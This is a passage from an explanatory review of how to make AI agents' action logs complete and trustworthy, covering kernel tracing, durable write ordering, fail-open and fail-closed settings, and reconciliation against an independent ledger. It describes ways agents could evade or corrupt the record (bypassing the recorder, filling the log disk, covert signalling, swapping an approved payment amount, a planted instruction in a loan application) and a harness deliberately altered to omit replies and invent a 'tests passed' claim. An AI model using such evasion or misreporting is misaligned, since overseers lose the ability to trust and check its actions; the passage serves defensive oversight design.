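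Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks in three programming languages. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for 5% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 1%. Few users would notice this, since a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to produce its output.

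These figures cover only calls that reached Aegis, so they measure the overhead of recording, not its coverage. Aegis also identifies the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of agents that delegated the work. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited a deployed system with known violations, and that their evidence comes from tools they built and hasn't been independently replicated.

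*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) puts its reference monitor outside the model. Checking policy and writing the log entry together took a median of 21.6 microseconds. The paper's testing has a similar gap. The connecting software returned the right result for one harmless task on each of six frameworks, but the researchers ran their 14 attack cases on only one pair of them. They expect the results to carry over to the other four but haven't tested this.

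### What a kernel trace adds

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026), King, Zhang and colleagues compared kernel traces with the records that agent software normally keeps. They collected 4,047 sessions, some harmless and some containing one of 17 kinds of attack, such as a tampered tool or a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Each session ran in its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes and files. For each session, they kept the agent's transcript, the list of available tools and a system-call trace averaging about 3,500 events.

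They then trained or prompted ten detectors to identify malicious sessions from the application records, the kernel trace, or both. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random malicious session above a random non-malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All ten did best with both sources on familiar kinds of attack, and seven did on attack families they had not seen before. On those unseen families, XGBoost, a standard method, scored 0.850 with both sources, up from 0.750 with its better single source. The other three detectors did best on the kernel trace alone, including the top scorer, a fine-tuned Llama model at 0.922.

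The averages for particular attacks give a better idea of what each source lacks.

| Attack | Application records | Kernel trace | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying secrets out through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Injecting commands into the shell | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Planting misleading references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

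In the first attack, a tampered tool read stored credentials and wrote them to a log. Both steps appeared in the kernel trace but not in the transcript. The planted references changed only text, so they left no distinctive pattern of system calls. But the scores measure how well detectors recognise attacks, not the share of actions that either source recorded. A detector can succeed on a very incomplete record if the recorded part is suspicious enough.

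King and colleagues list three attacks that neither source is designed to reveal: changing only the content of a tool's result, signalling through the time between calls, and hiding messages in blank spaces. They captured the list of tools only at the start of each session, so they would miss later changes. The tracing program ran inside the agent's container, where a capable agent might interfere with it. Interference would leave a trace, but none of the detectors used that trace.

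Their method links each event to a session but not to a particular tool call. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag. This separation depends on each session having its own container. The researchers exclude agents that run as ordinary processes on a shared server, agents that were already running when tracing began, and agents built into desktop applications. The wholesale firm would therefore have to start its nightly agent in a fresh container with tracing already on. Even then, it would know which files the session opened but not which instruction led to each.

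### Joining the instruction to its effect

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) addresses the problem of connecting an instruction with a process. The system keeps what was "reported by the agent" in one file and what was "observed by the machine" in another. An agent's report that it ran a command doesn't prove that a process started. Likewise, seeing a process contact a server isn't enough by itself to identify which agent requested the contact. A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one because it may blame one agent for another's action.

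ExecWeave can propose links between the two files, using a deliberately cautious rule. For a reported command *s*, it searches for processes that started after the report. The search ends after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent reports another command. Let *K(s)* be the set of processes in that window whose program name or arguments fit the command. The link is then

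φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and no link otherwise.

If two agents each run `python reconcile.py` within the same second, both processes match either agent's command, so ExecWeave links neither. When exactly one process matches, it draws the link but labels it as inferred, not as proof of cause. Each finding in the combined record has an evidence grade. The highest, A, is for system calls that the recorder traced to a process, and D is for inferred links. A finding gets the lowest grade of any evidence it depends on, so one inferred link makes it a D even if everything else is an A.

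The rule can fail if the record of processes is incomplete. Wong and Chen deleted the true process from a test record and left one similar process. ExecWeave linked the command to the similar process because it was the only candidate left. On the same tests, a simpler rule that compared only the program's location did as well, so the tests support declining to choose between candidates but not the more elaborate matching.

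ExecWeave's portable recorder, which works on several operating systems, checks at intervals which processes exist and often misses some. The researchers tested this by starting short-lived processes and counting how many it detected.

| Process's median lifetime | Interval between checks | Processes seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
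| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A quick file deletion could easily happen between two checks. A stronger recorder for Linux follows system calls directly, but only within the group of processes it was told to trace. The portable version also made three test workloads, all heavy on files and child processes, take between 62.3% and 408.8% longer. ExecWeave has joined the two views in one real agent run, with four model requests, so there is little evidence yet of how often its links would be right in ordinary use.

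### A "kernel" that depends on agents to report

A recorder can be called a "kernel" even if actions don't have to pass it. In *Right to History*, Jing Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers, and presents PunkGo, a "sovereignty kernel" meant to provide one. PunkGo is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system and records actions without carrying them out. An agent runs a command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format, adds an entry to a hash tree and returns a receipt.

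Zhang sketches a proof that PunkGo's log is complete in a restricted sense. Every submitted action gets an entry if the agent has permission for it and enough "energy", a budget that limits how much each agent can do. In a test with 20 actions, PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones and rejected the other five without recording them. Zhang defends this as a trade-off and suggests logging rejections as an optional extension. Without that extension, the log would omit the 01:15 refusal and still meet Zhang's definition of completeness.

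A more serious gap arises because, in this design, the agent makes a change first and reports it afterwards. In another test, an agent with a budget of 100 units submitted changes that used 15 each. PunkGo accepted six and rejected the seventh, because only 10 units remained. But a rejected change could already be on the disk, with no entry. An agent could also fail to report a change. Zhang acknowledges that PunkGo records what agents claim to have done, and suggests comparing the claims with system-call traces in future.

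By Anderson's standard, PunkGo protects its entries against tampering by agents but isn't always invoked. It would come much closer to meeting the standard if agents could change files and run commands only through a component that recorded each request first. This would rarely be too slow. PunkGo takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), writing an audit entry inside the agent software took 76 to 86 microseconds, though without waiting for the disk to confirm the write.

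### Removing the other routes

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared controls at different positions against a kernel-level record of what agents did, and found that a control's position determines which actions it can check and how much detail it can inspect. A firm therefore has to choose a recording point and either remove the routes around it or state which actions the record doesn't cover.

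A firm can remove routes around the recorder by running the agent in a container or virtual machine whose only network connection leads to the gateway, as Dai and colleagues did with the sandbox in their study. A script that tries to upload a spreadsheet directly to an outside server then fails, whichever tool started it. Many agent systems lack this protection. Of the projects that *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined, 31% ran tools in containers with file and network controls, 45% only put them in separate processes, and 17% ran them directly on the host machine.

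The firm can also keep passwords and access keys only at the gateway. The agent sends a database query without a password, and the gateway records the query, adds the password and passes it on. If the agent finds a direct route to the database, the server refuses the connection because the agent has no password. This works only if no copy of the password remains in a configuration file or old script that the agent can read, and employees don't use the same password by other routes.

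Neither measure replaces the other. An agent needs none of the firm's passwords to upload a file to a public website, so keeping the credentials at the gateway wouldn't stop it. And if the agent can reach the database over the office network, restricting its internet access doesn't make it use the gateway.

Anderson argued similarly that a system for answering database queries could be secure even on the computers of 1972 if it checked every reference to the data and gave its users no other facilities, in particular no way to write programs. An agent with a command shell can write programs. The wholesale firm's agent reads folders, queries invoices and sends reminders, so the firm could replace the shell with three narrow tools and have far fewer routes around the recorder to close.

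The firm should test the result, for example by trying to reach an outside server from inside the container. But a failed attempt shows only that one route is closed. Anderson said that when teams tried to break into a computer to test its security and failed, nobody knew whether it was secure. This is why the third requirement matters. An auditor can read all of a network rule that permits one destination, but can't do the same for a server with hundreds of exceptions.

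The gateway won't record file edits inside the container or calls that the harness refuses. The firm could add a kernel trace to capture the edits and a proxy in front of the model to capture the refused calls. If it doesn't, it should state in the record that the log covers every e-mail and database query made with the agent's credentials during the night, but not file edits inside the container or calls that the harness refused.

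## Making an action wait until its record is stored

Even a recorder that every action must pass through can lose entries if an action can run before its entry is on disk. Suppose the wholesale firm's mail gateway holds new log entries in memory and copies them to disk every few seconds. The agent's e-mail leaves at 01:16:04, and the gateway loses power at 01:16:05. The customer receives the PDF, but when the gateway restarts, its log has no entry for the e-mail.

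An entry is *durable* once it would survive a crash. When a program writes an entry to a file, the operating system normally keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. To be sure the entry is durable, the program must request a *flush* to disk and wait for it to finish, which takes far longer than writing to memory.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) applies this to a service that decides whether an agent's request may go ahead. If the service answers first and stores the entry afterwards, a crash in between leaves an answered request with no entry. No queue or cryptographic proof removes that interval. Beshane's prototype therefore returns a signed receipt with each answer, containing `durable=true` if the service finished storing the entry before answering and `durable=false` if the entry was still in memory. Anyone who keeps the receipts knows which entries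 a crash could have erased.

### Losses from queues and shared files

PayPal lost entries this way in production. Its gateway connects more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of applications to language models from several vendors. In the first design, a service queued usage records in memory and sent them on in the background. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, report that this queue "lost data silently" when it was full, when repeated attempts to send a record had failed, when a server was shutting down, or when a client disconnected before the end of a response.

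PayPal moved the record to the access log of Envoy, the proxy software that handles every request. Envoy writes an entry even when a stream breaks off or the gateway rejects the request. An Envoy crash can still lose up to one flush interval of entries, which is a few seconds, and a machine failure can lose a few seconds of entries not yet sent elsewhere. Envoy also discarded the fields identifying the user and application unless its configuration explicitly allowed them. The engineers discovered the empty columns only when they ran an end-to-end test against a real Envoy.

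Other software drops entries by design. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA) keeps its decision logs in a memory buffer, uploads them periodically and discards the oldest when the buffer fills.

A log can also lose entries when several programs write to it at once, even without a crash or a full queue. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which separate components plan, approve, execute and audit an agent's commands and share one log file. When the tests ran one after another, the log held every approval decision, execution, receipt and closing entry. Jing then had several processes write to the log at the same time.

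| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The file also contained 12 torn lines, and the log reader skipped malformed lines without a warning. Jing fixed the losses with a lock that admits one writer at a time, a single write per entry and a flush. After that, no entries disappeared in five repetitions with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. Loss rates in ordinary use would depend on how often writes collide. But the wholesale firm already runs two agents at once, and if both append to one file without a lock, testing either agent alone won't reveal the problem.

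### Committing the entry before the answer

*No Decision Without a Record* uses a refund to show what can happen when an action doesn't wait for its record to be stored. A service allows an agent to refund $450, and the agent pays. A moment later, the database that holds the log crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the shortened hash chain still verifies, but an auditor can't find out who authorized the payment.

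The paper's author, Animesh Shaw, built a decision service called Oathpost that is meant to rule this out. A library in the agent's software asks the service about each tool call and waits for the answer. The service then works through seven steps:

1. It checks that it is using the current version of the policy.
2. It reads counters of the agent's recent calls from Redis, a fast in-memory store.
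3. It identifies the call's target and looks up the tool in PostgreSQL, a database.
4. Two independent policy engines, one of them OPA, evaluate every rule and must agree.
5. It checks delegated permissions, approvals, budgets and any emergency stop.
6. It adds an entry to the customer's hash chain in PostgreSQL and commits it, which includes the flush to disk.
7. It builds the answer and sends it.

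If step 6 fails, the service has no answer to send, so it returns an error without a decision. It does the same if an earlier step fails, except that it can continue without Redis for agents with less strict settings. In that case it marks the affected rules in the entry as "not evaluated".

Shaw defines a complete record by five properties:

- *Answer recorded*: if a client received a decision, the chain holds exactly one entry for it, with the same outcome.
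- *Single record*: no request has more than one decision entry.
- *No phantom record*: every decision entry belongs to a request that a client sent.
- *Chain intact*: the sequence numbers have no gaps and every hash is correct.
- *Fail mode honoured*: an agent that must stop when the service is unavailable runs a call only after a recorded approval. For an agent that may continue, every call that ran has either a decision entry or a note that it ran without one.

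The first property is the promise that gives the paper its title. Let C be the chain, r a request and e an entry. Let out(r) be what the client received, op the identifier that a request shares with its entry, eff(e) the decision stored in the entry, and told(r) the decision the client was given. Then

out(r) = decision(e) ⇒ |{x ∈ C : x = e}| = 1 ∧ op(e) = op(r) ∧ eff(e) = told(r).

Only the client has access to told(r), so nobody can check this property from the chain alone. For the experiment, Shaw had the client keep its own log of every request and answer, and wrote a checker that compared this log with the chain.

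### Thirteen faults and a weakened control

In each run, Shaw sent the service 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, caused a fault after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40. The 13 faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network to it, filling its storage, and killing the decision service itself three times in the same run. Shaw tested each fault in five runs and did five more without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The table shows some of the faults.

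| Condition (five runs each) | Decision received | Refused | No answer | No answer, but recorded | Answered after 2 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 11,139 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Database killed | 8,335 | 2,804 | 0 | 0 | 221 |
| Database slowed by 50 ms each way | 8,609 | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
| Storage full | 9,303 | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision service killed | 9,555 | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
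| Redis killed | 9,494 | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| All 70 runs | 125,112 | 29,166 | 1,668 | 287 | 4,548 |

All 125,112 decisions that clients received were in the chain. The checker found no duplicates and no entries without a request, and every chain passed verification. When the storage filled up, the service kept making decisions for a few seconds until the last 512 kilobytes were used, then refused every request until Shaw freed some space.

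With PostgreSQL's normal setting, the database crash erased no decisions that clients had already received in five runs. To test whether the checker could detect such losses, Shaw repeated the crash with *asynchronous commit*, a setting under which PostgreSQL reports an entry as committed before flushing it to disk. In these five runs, the crash erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one per run, yet every chain still verified. All seven answers had gone out between 2 milliseconds before the kill command and 75 milliseconds after it.

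PostgreSQL's documentation warns against asynchronous commit when a client will act outside the database on the assumption that its entry will last. An agent does this after it receives permission. An operator who turns on asynchronous commit for speed would see no difference in the log until a crash.

The results are good evidence that the ordering works for these faults, but they come from a single laptop that was also doing other work. None of the 125,112 decisions was lost, but Shaw does not treat them as independent trials, because entries are at risk only in the fraction of a second around a fault, and most faults occurred just five times. The result therefore does not support the bound that independent trials would give, which is a chance of losing a decision below 2.4 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Shaw stopped programs but did not cut the power or simulate a dishonest operator,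 who could delete recent entries that no outside anchor covers. Shaw also wrote both the service and the checker, and the weakened control shows only that the checker can detect missing entries, not duplicates or phantoms. Finally, Shaw assumes that every call reaches the service.

### Why the chain lists decisions, not executions

The faults did produce entries for decisions that clients never received or received too late. In 287 cases the service committed the entry but no answer reached the client. Another 4,548 answers, 3.6% of all decisions, arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's library would already have timed out. One request got an error although its entry survived, because the database crashed after committing the entry but before confirming the commit to the service.

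A strict agent would not have run any of these calls, yet the chain may show them as allowed. Committing the entry first ensures that no decision reaches the client unrecorded, but it leaves some entries for actions that never took place. Better ordering can't eliminate these entries, because the service stores the entry on one machine and the client receives the decision on another, and no protocol can do both in a single step over an unreliable network. An "allow" entry therefore proves that the service allowed the call, but not that the refund went out.

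A second entry, written after the action, can help establish the action's outcome. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested software that reserves an entry before sending an action, marks the entry as in progress, and completes it once there is evidence of the outcome. If the software crashes after the action but before completing the entry, it checks the target system's records on restart. It determined the outcome in all 100 such crashes. With the same log but no such check, all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous.

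Guessing is risky because retrying may repeat the action. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, each of three simpler configurations repeated the action in 117 tests, while the full system never did. Xu controlled the target and designed it to recognise repeated requests and report what had happened. A bank might offer both features, but an ordinary mail server may not.

### Holding back the action itself

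Oathpost's library follows the decision it receives, but a client that ignored a refusal could still act. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) can prevent this by placing a proxy in front of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy holds each consequential call in an *outbox* and releases it only after the proposal, the decision and any human approval are durably stored in the log. If the decision is a refusal, the tool never receives the call. Janus also has a library for agents that don't use the proxy, but like Oathpost's, it depends on the client's cooperation.

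Arslan tested Janus by killing its coordinator at every step of 14 scenarios, 144 times within one process and 81 times through the running service. Each interrupted task reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted one. In a longer test, Arslan killed and restarted the log's writer 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no damage to the log.

Durability also depends on where the entry is stored. Janus can copy its log to a second process, which takes over if the first fails. In a separate test, Arslan killed the first process in the middle of a stream of writes. The copy lacked one acknowledged write in 40, yet its log still passed verification. The missing write was still on the original's disk, but it would have been lost if that disk had failed too. An operator who relies on a standby copy should ask whether the service waits for the copy before acknowledging a write.

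The entry must also describe the action that runs. Arslan found that an early version of Janus tied a person's approval to a numbered attempt rather than to its contents. An agent could change the amount while the approval request was pending, so an approval for 100 could release a payment of 1,000,000. Every entry was in the log before the payment, and Janus had passed all its own checks. Janus now locks the details of a proposal when it asks for approval. Arslan had to close five more ways around the first version of this repair.

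Storing a record before acting on it does not make the record accurate. In a lending test, an instruction planted in an application made the model output a requested amount of €4,000, although Arslan had labelled the application as €40,000. Janus checked the €4,000 against the €5,000 limit. When Arslan replaced the model that judged applications with one that approved everything, Janus paid the €4,000. The record was complete, but the decision it described was based on the wrong amount.

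### What the wait costs

At low load, writing the entry took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds Oathpost spent working on each decision, or 45%. That would hardly slow a single agent. The wholesale firm's agent, for example, made only five calls in 15 minutes.

This design limits how many decisions one customer can get per second, because entries must join the customer's hash chain one at a time. The service locks the chain for about 13 milliseconds to add each entry, which allows roughly 77 entries a second however many programs are waiting. In Shaw's tests, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. Separate customers have separate chains, and four together got about 3.1 times as many decisions per second as one.

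The rate Oathpost reached on a laptop would be too slow for a busy shared gateway. PayPal reports a peak of 60,000 requests a minute from a single application, or 1,000 a second, which is 17 times Oathpost's rate. However, PayPal uses far larger hardware and does not make each request wait for a log flush.

The flush took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Most of the rest went on preparing the entry and on messages between the service and the database. Asynchronous commit therefore raised the median rate only from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second, which is within the variation between runs. An operator of this system would gain almost nothing by risking the loss of entries. Distance from the database matters more. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, clients received about one decision a second.

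Beshane's faster prototype shows the opposite pattern. With four threads, when it left entries in memory, it handled 27,193 requests a second and the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds. When it flushed each entry, it handled about 242 a second and the delay was 16 milliseconds. Adding threads didn't help, since each entry still had to wait its turn. This is compatible with the earlier result because Beshane's program did so little other work that the flush took up nearly all of the time.

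Janus added a median of 5.39 milliseconds to an action when it handled one at a time, but 65.9 milliseconds with 256 at once, well over its budget of 25. Xu's full system ran at about one-seventh the speed of a version without its safeguards. That slowdown includes the effect of the safeguards against repeated actions as well as the time taken to store entries.

One remedy is to store several entries in one flush and send their answers when it finishes. Another is to combine the database messages for an entry into one. Both would still store each entry before sending its answer, but Shaw has measured neither.

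### When the entry can't be stored

Eventually a disk will fill up or a database will stop, so the operator must decide in advance what happens to the next action. A *fail-closed* system blocks it. A *fail-open* system lets it run, and should write a *gap marker*, an entry showing that an action ran without a normal record.

Oathpost offers both settings. For fail-open agents, its library writes the gap marker to a file on the agent's machine and flushes it before the call runs, so the marker doesn't depend on the database that has just failed. Shaw tested Oathpost with 17,810 calls. In some runs, the database, the decision service or Redis crashed. Fail-closed agents had 364 calls refused, and none of their calls ran without a recorded approval. Every call by a fail-open agent had a decision entry, a gap marker or both.

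Sixty-five calls had both a gap marker and an entry in the chain. When Redis failed, the service took so long to decide that the library stopped waiting, wrote a gap marker and ran the call. The service's own entry appeared in the chain afterwards. Neither record is false, but anyone adding up recorded and unrecorded actions would count these calls twice. Shaw suggests linking each marker to the decision the library had stopped waiting for. The tests did not include a crash of the agent's own machine, which could destroy the file of markers before the library delivered it.

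Failing closed suits a payment, which can usually wait until someone repairs the log. Suppose the wholesale firm has another agent that monitors its cold store at night and restarts a freezer when the temperature rises. If the log's disk is full, a fail-closed agent would not restart the freezer, and the food would spoil. The firm would do better to let the restart run and keep a gap marker.

Sasidharan and colleagues make a similar distinction between functions. PayPal's gateway fails closed on access control and data protection, because those rules must still apply during an outage to protect anyone. It fails open on monitoring, on the principle that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage". Its traffic includes live voice calls, so blocking it whenever monitoring failed would cut customers off mid-conversation. That is a good reason to keep calls running, but it means gaps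 in the records are most likely when the system is in trouble, which is when an investigator is most likely to need those records.

*NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder, generally fails open. Recording "never blocks the workload" (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), so an error in the recorder does not stop the agent. When the recorder drops events, it writes the number dropped to a health file, which the hashes that seal the run also cover. A reader can therefore see that the record has a gap, and nobody can edit the count undetected. But a count is much less informative than a marker for each dropped event. If the file reports three dropped events, the reader can't tell whether they were folder reads or payments.

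A firm can choose a different setting for each class of tool. *No Decision Without a Record* summarises another recorder, Tracekit, that works this way. If the component that signs entries is unreachable, tools in a closed class stop working, while tools in an open class continue and the component later writes a signed gap record. In 30 forced crashes for each of its storage settings, Tracekit lost no acknowledged entry. Its developers caution that killing the program can't reveal losses from a delayed flush, because data already handed to the operating system survives. Finding those losses would take a test that stops the whole machine.

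Software can block an action only if it tries to store an entry before sending the action. In 75 of 100 tests in which Xu made the storage of evidence fail, the software refused to mark the action as finished. But it tried to store the evidence only after sending the action, so the refusal could not prevent the action. The refusal did leave an open entry for someone to investigate, which is better than a false report of success.

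Failing open also lets an agent escape the record if it can cause the failure. An agent with a command shell might fill the disk that holds the log. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) reports an easier way, in which one of Oathpost's connections to coding agents never consulted the decision service if a call contained a very large whole number. Under the fail-closed setting, the software refused the call but did not log the refusal. Under the fail-open setting, it did not stop the call, and the only trace was a higher count of gaps. Fail-open is Oathpost's default, even for agents whose policy is supposed to block forbidden calls, so an operator who wants calls to wait for a record has to change the setting.

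## Comparing the agent's log with an independent record

Even if every action must wait for its log entry, the operator still has to trust the component that writes the entries. The operator can check that component by comparing its log with a record of the same actions kept by a *second writer*, which is a party or component outside the harness's control. This comparison is called *reconciliation*.

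### How to match two records

Suppose the wholesale firm puts a recording proxy between its agent and the model's provider. For the overnight run, the proxy holds all five tool calls that the model output. The harness's log has only four of them, because it leaves out refusals. Suppose it also ends with a line that the model never produced, saying that the agent checked the PDF for bank account numbers. The firm can compare the two records in four steps:

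1. Split both records into *units* of the same kind, such as one tool call or one statement by the model.
2. Look in the harness's log for each unit in the proxy's record. The 01:15 call has no counterpart, so the log omits it.
3. Look in the proxy's record for each unit in the harness's log. The line about bank account numbers has no counterpart, so the harness may have invented it.
4. Where two units describe the same call, compare their details.

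Step 2 lists the units that are in the proxy's record but not in the harness's log, and step 3 lists those that are in the log but not in the proxy's record. If the matching uses the full text, a rewritten log entry appears in both lists, with the original wording in the first and the new wording in the second. An action missing from both records appears in neither list.

The fourth step matters when the matching uses only a name or a time. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. In their design, the agent writes its own account of each step, and three separate recorders log its requests to tool servers, its shell commands and its file changes. After the run, a script compares the records and scores their agreement from 0 to 1. Vispute and Kadam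 have not yet published measurements.

Splitting the records is difficult because one log may store three calls as a single entry or shorten a long result. The matching must also be one-to-one. If a bank receives two identical payments and the log lists one, a rule that requires only that each payment have a counterpart will match both to the same entry.

### Mutual records in PeerReview

The method comes from research on distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed it in *PeerReview* for computers, or *nodes*, whose owners may not trust one another.

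Each node keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. When node A sends a message to node B, A logs the message and attaches a signed hash of its log up to that entry. B logs the message too and returns a signed hash of its own log. Each node then holds proof that the other logged the exchange. If A later produces a log without the message, the hashes in that log will not match the one A signed, and B can show this to anyone. B also cannot invent a message from A, because the entry for a received message must include A's signature.

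Other nodes act as witnesses. They collect the signed hashes, request the log behind them, and feed the logged inputs to a correct copy of the node's software. If the copy's outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses *expose* the node and publish the evidence. If a node fails to answer or acknowledge a message, they *suspect* it, because the network may have delayed the message. The node can clear itself by answering.

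The full guarantee holds only if the node or at least one of its witnesses is honest, and it covers only faults that affect an honest node. Witnesses also add considerable overhead. In a test on a peer-to-peer e-mail system, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second. A file server with two witnesses could handle only about a third as many requests, although postponing the audits to quiet periods recovered most of the lost capacity.

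Replaying a log works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing groups of agents, traces its record back to PeerReview. It describes a later system, CSAR, which handled randomness by logging the random choices as well. AUDITA stores a random seed and a hash of the model for similar reasons. But a firm that rents a model from a provider usually can't rerun it exactly, and there is no reference program that defines how an agent should chase an overdue invoice. PeerReview also has the other party to each exchange keep its own account, and this transfers more easily to agents.

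### Sixteen frameworks without a second writer

Dai and colleagues examined whether sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, kept a tamper-evident log that an outsider could check against something the framework had not written. None fully met this standard. Three partly met it because they kept an append-only audit log, and the other thirteen did not meet it at all.

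They also graded each framework's session records. Fourteen frameworks either kept no durable record or kept one but rewrote or deleted it in normal use. The other two, aider and deepseek-harness, kept an append-only record with a single writer.

A language model did the scoring and had to quote the file and line behind each score. A second model from another vendor rescored every framework and also found none that met the standard. Human reviewers checked 33 scores on other properties and agreed with 26, but they did not check the scores for tamper-evident logs, so the finding that no framework met the standard rests on models' reading of the code. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

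### False and missing entries under a valid seal

To test whether a seal would help, Dai and colleagues modified aider, a programming agent, so that it falsified its own record as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had not produced, which said that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. A hash chain over aider's record passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness computed the hashes from whatever it wrote.

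The researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent 28 times with GPT-5.5 and compared its records with the model's replies. The records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls, and 19 of the runs had at least one missing. SWE-agent had refused 21 of the missing calls because the model made several at once, and 14 because they included an argument it doesn't accept. The researchers could not explain the other two.

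The size of the gap depended on the model. SWE-agent dropped 27 parallel calls across 12 of 28 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the checks found misleading gaps or entries in only four runs with Claude Sonnet 5. The logging code was the same each time, so a firm could lower its log's coverage by switching to a model that makes more parallel calls. At least 35 of the 37 missing calls never ran, so a firm whose boundary covers only completed actions would not count them as omissions. The firm in the overnight example would count them, because it wants to know about refused e-mails.

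### What readers notice without a second record

An experienced reader might still sense that something is wrong with a log, and Dai and colleagues tested this with three language models as readers. The logs came from 140 runs, in which five harnesses each attempted 14 programming tasks twice, for at most seven minutes a run. With each log, the reader received two files the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The reader had to name the fault the agent was fixing and quote evidence for the answer.

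In a separate test, a script deleted, rewrote or invented one entry in copies of 115 logs. The readers saw the altered and unaltered copies in separate sessions and had to say whether each one had been changed.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named the fault, using the log | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Named the fault, using only the final code | 17% | 14% | 3% |
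| Quotations the reader believed had support beyond the agent's own words | 86.7% | 96.2% | 94.0% |
| Quotations that did have such support | 68.8% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Quotations from text written outside the harness | 21.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Altered logs identified as altered | 48.7% | 85.2% | 48.7% |
| Unaltered logs wrongly identified as altered | 5.2% | 41.7% | 20.0% |

All three AI readers usually identified the fault, but they overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Gemini caught the most altered logs but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the fewest false alarms and caught about half of the alterations. Human readers did worse, with a majority vote of three people per log catching 36.5% of the altered logs and wrongly flagging 9.6% of the unaltered ones.

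Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's records were faithful, it doubted all 14 records with the invented paragraph. It doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro doubted more of the faithful records than of the incomplete ones. A missing reply may leave no visible gap, whereas a reader can question a claim that all tests passed if there is no test output beside it.

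### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues therefore used a script to compare each record with a *ledger* kept outside the harness. They placed recorders at two points that a harness can't bypass. A proxy stores every request to the model and every reply, and the sandbox logs each process that starts, its exit code, and each file that changes. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest row. A separate program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so that later edits show up.

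*AgentSight* (2025) had already observed agents' model traffic and system calls from outside, using eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside an operating system's kernel. The ledger study's new part is its comparison of the ledger with the harness's record. The units compared are single pieces of text from the model, sets of tool arguments and tool outputs. There are two checks. The *query* reports units that are in the ledger but missing from the harness's record, and the *reverse check* reports units that are in the record but missing from the ledger.

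The recorders and the query take about 230 lines of code. Each record format also needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting it into units, and three of the five formats need a list of exemptions for units such as notes that the harness writes itself and never sends to the model. The exemptions depend on a unit's place in the record or its relation to the logged traffic. If they depended on particular phrases, a harness could hide a false entry by putting one of those phrases in it.

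The ledger is useful only if the harness can't write to it or get around it. In the later tests, the harness and the outside recorder used separate database accounts, and the harness's only network connection led to the proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs under these conditions. The proxy added a median delay of about one millisecond per call.

### How many alterations the checks found

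In the 28 runs where aider falsified its record, the query reported all 14 missing replies and the reverse check reported all 14 invented paragraphs. The two checks reported 98 of the 115 altered copies used to test the readers. This test favoured the checks because Dai and colleagues had written the rules using those runs and could compare each altered copy with its original. An auditor would have only one copy of an unfamiliar record, so the next tests used one copy at a time.

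| Test | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | All alterations | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
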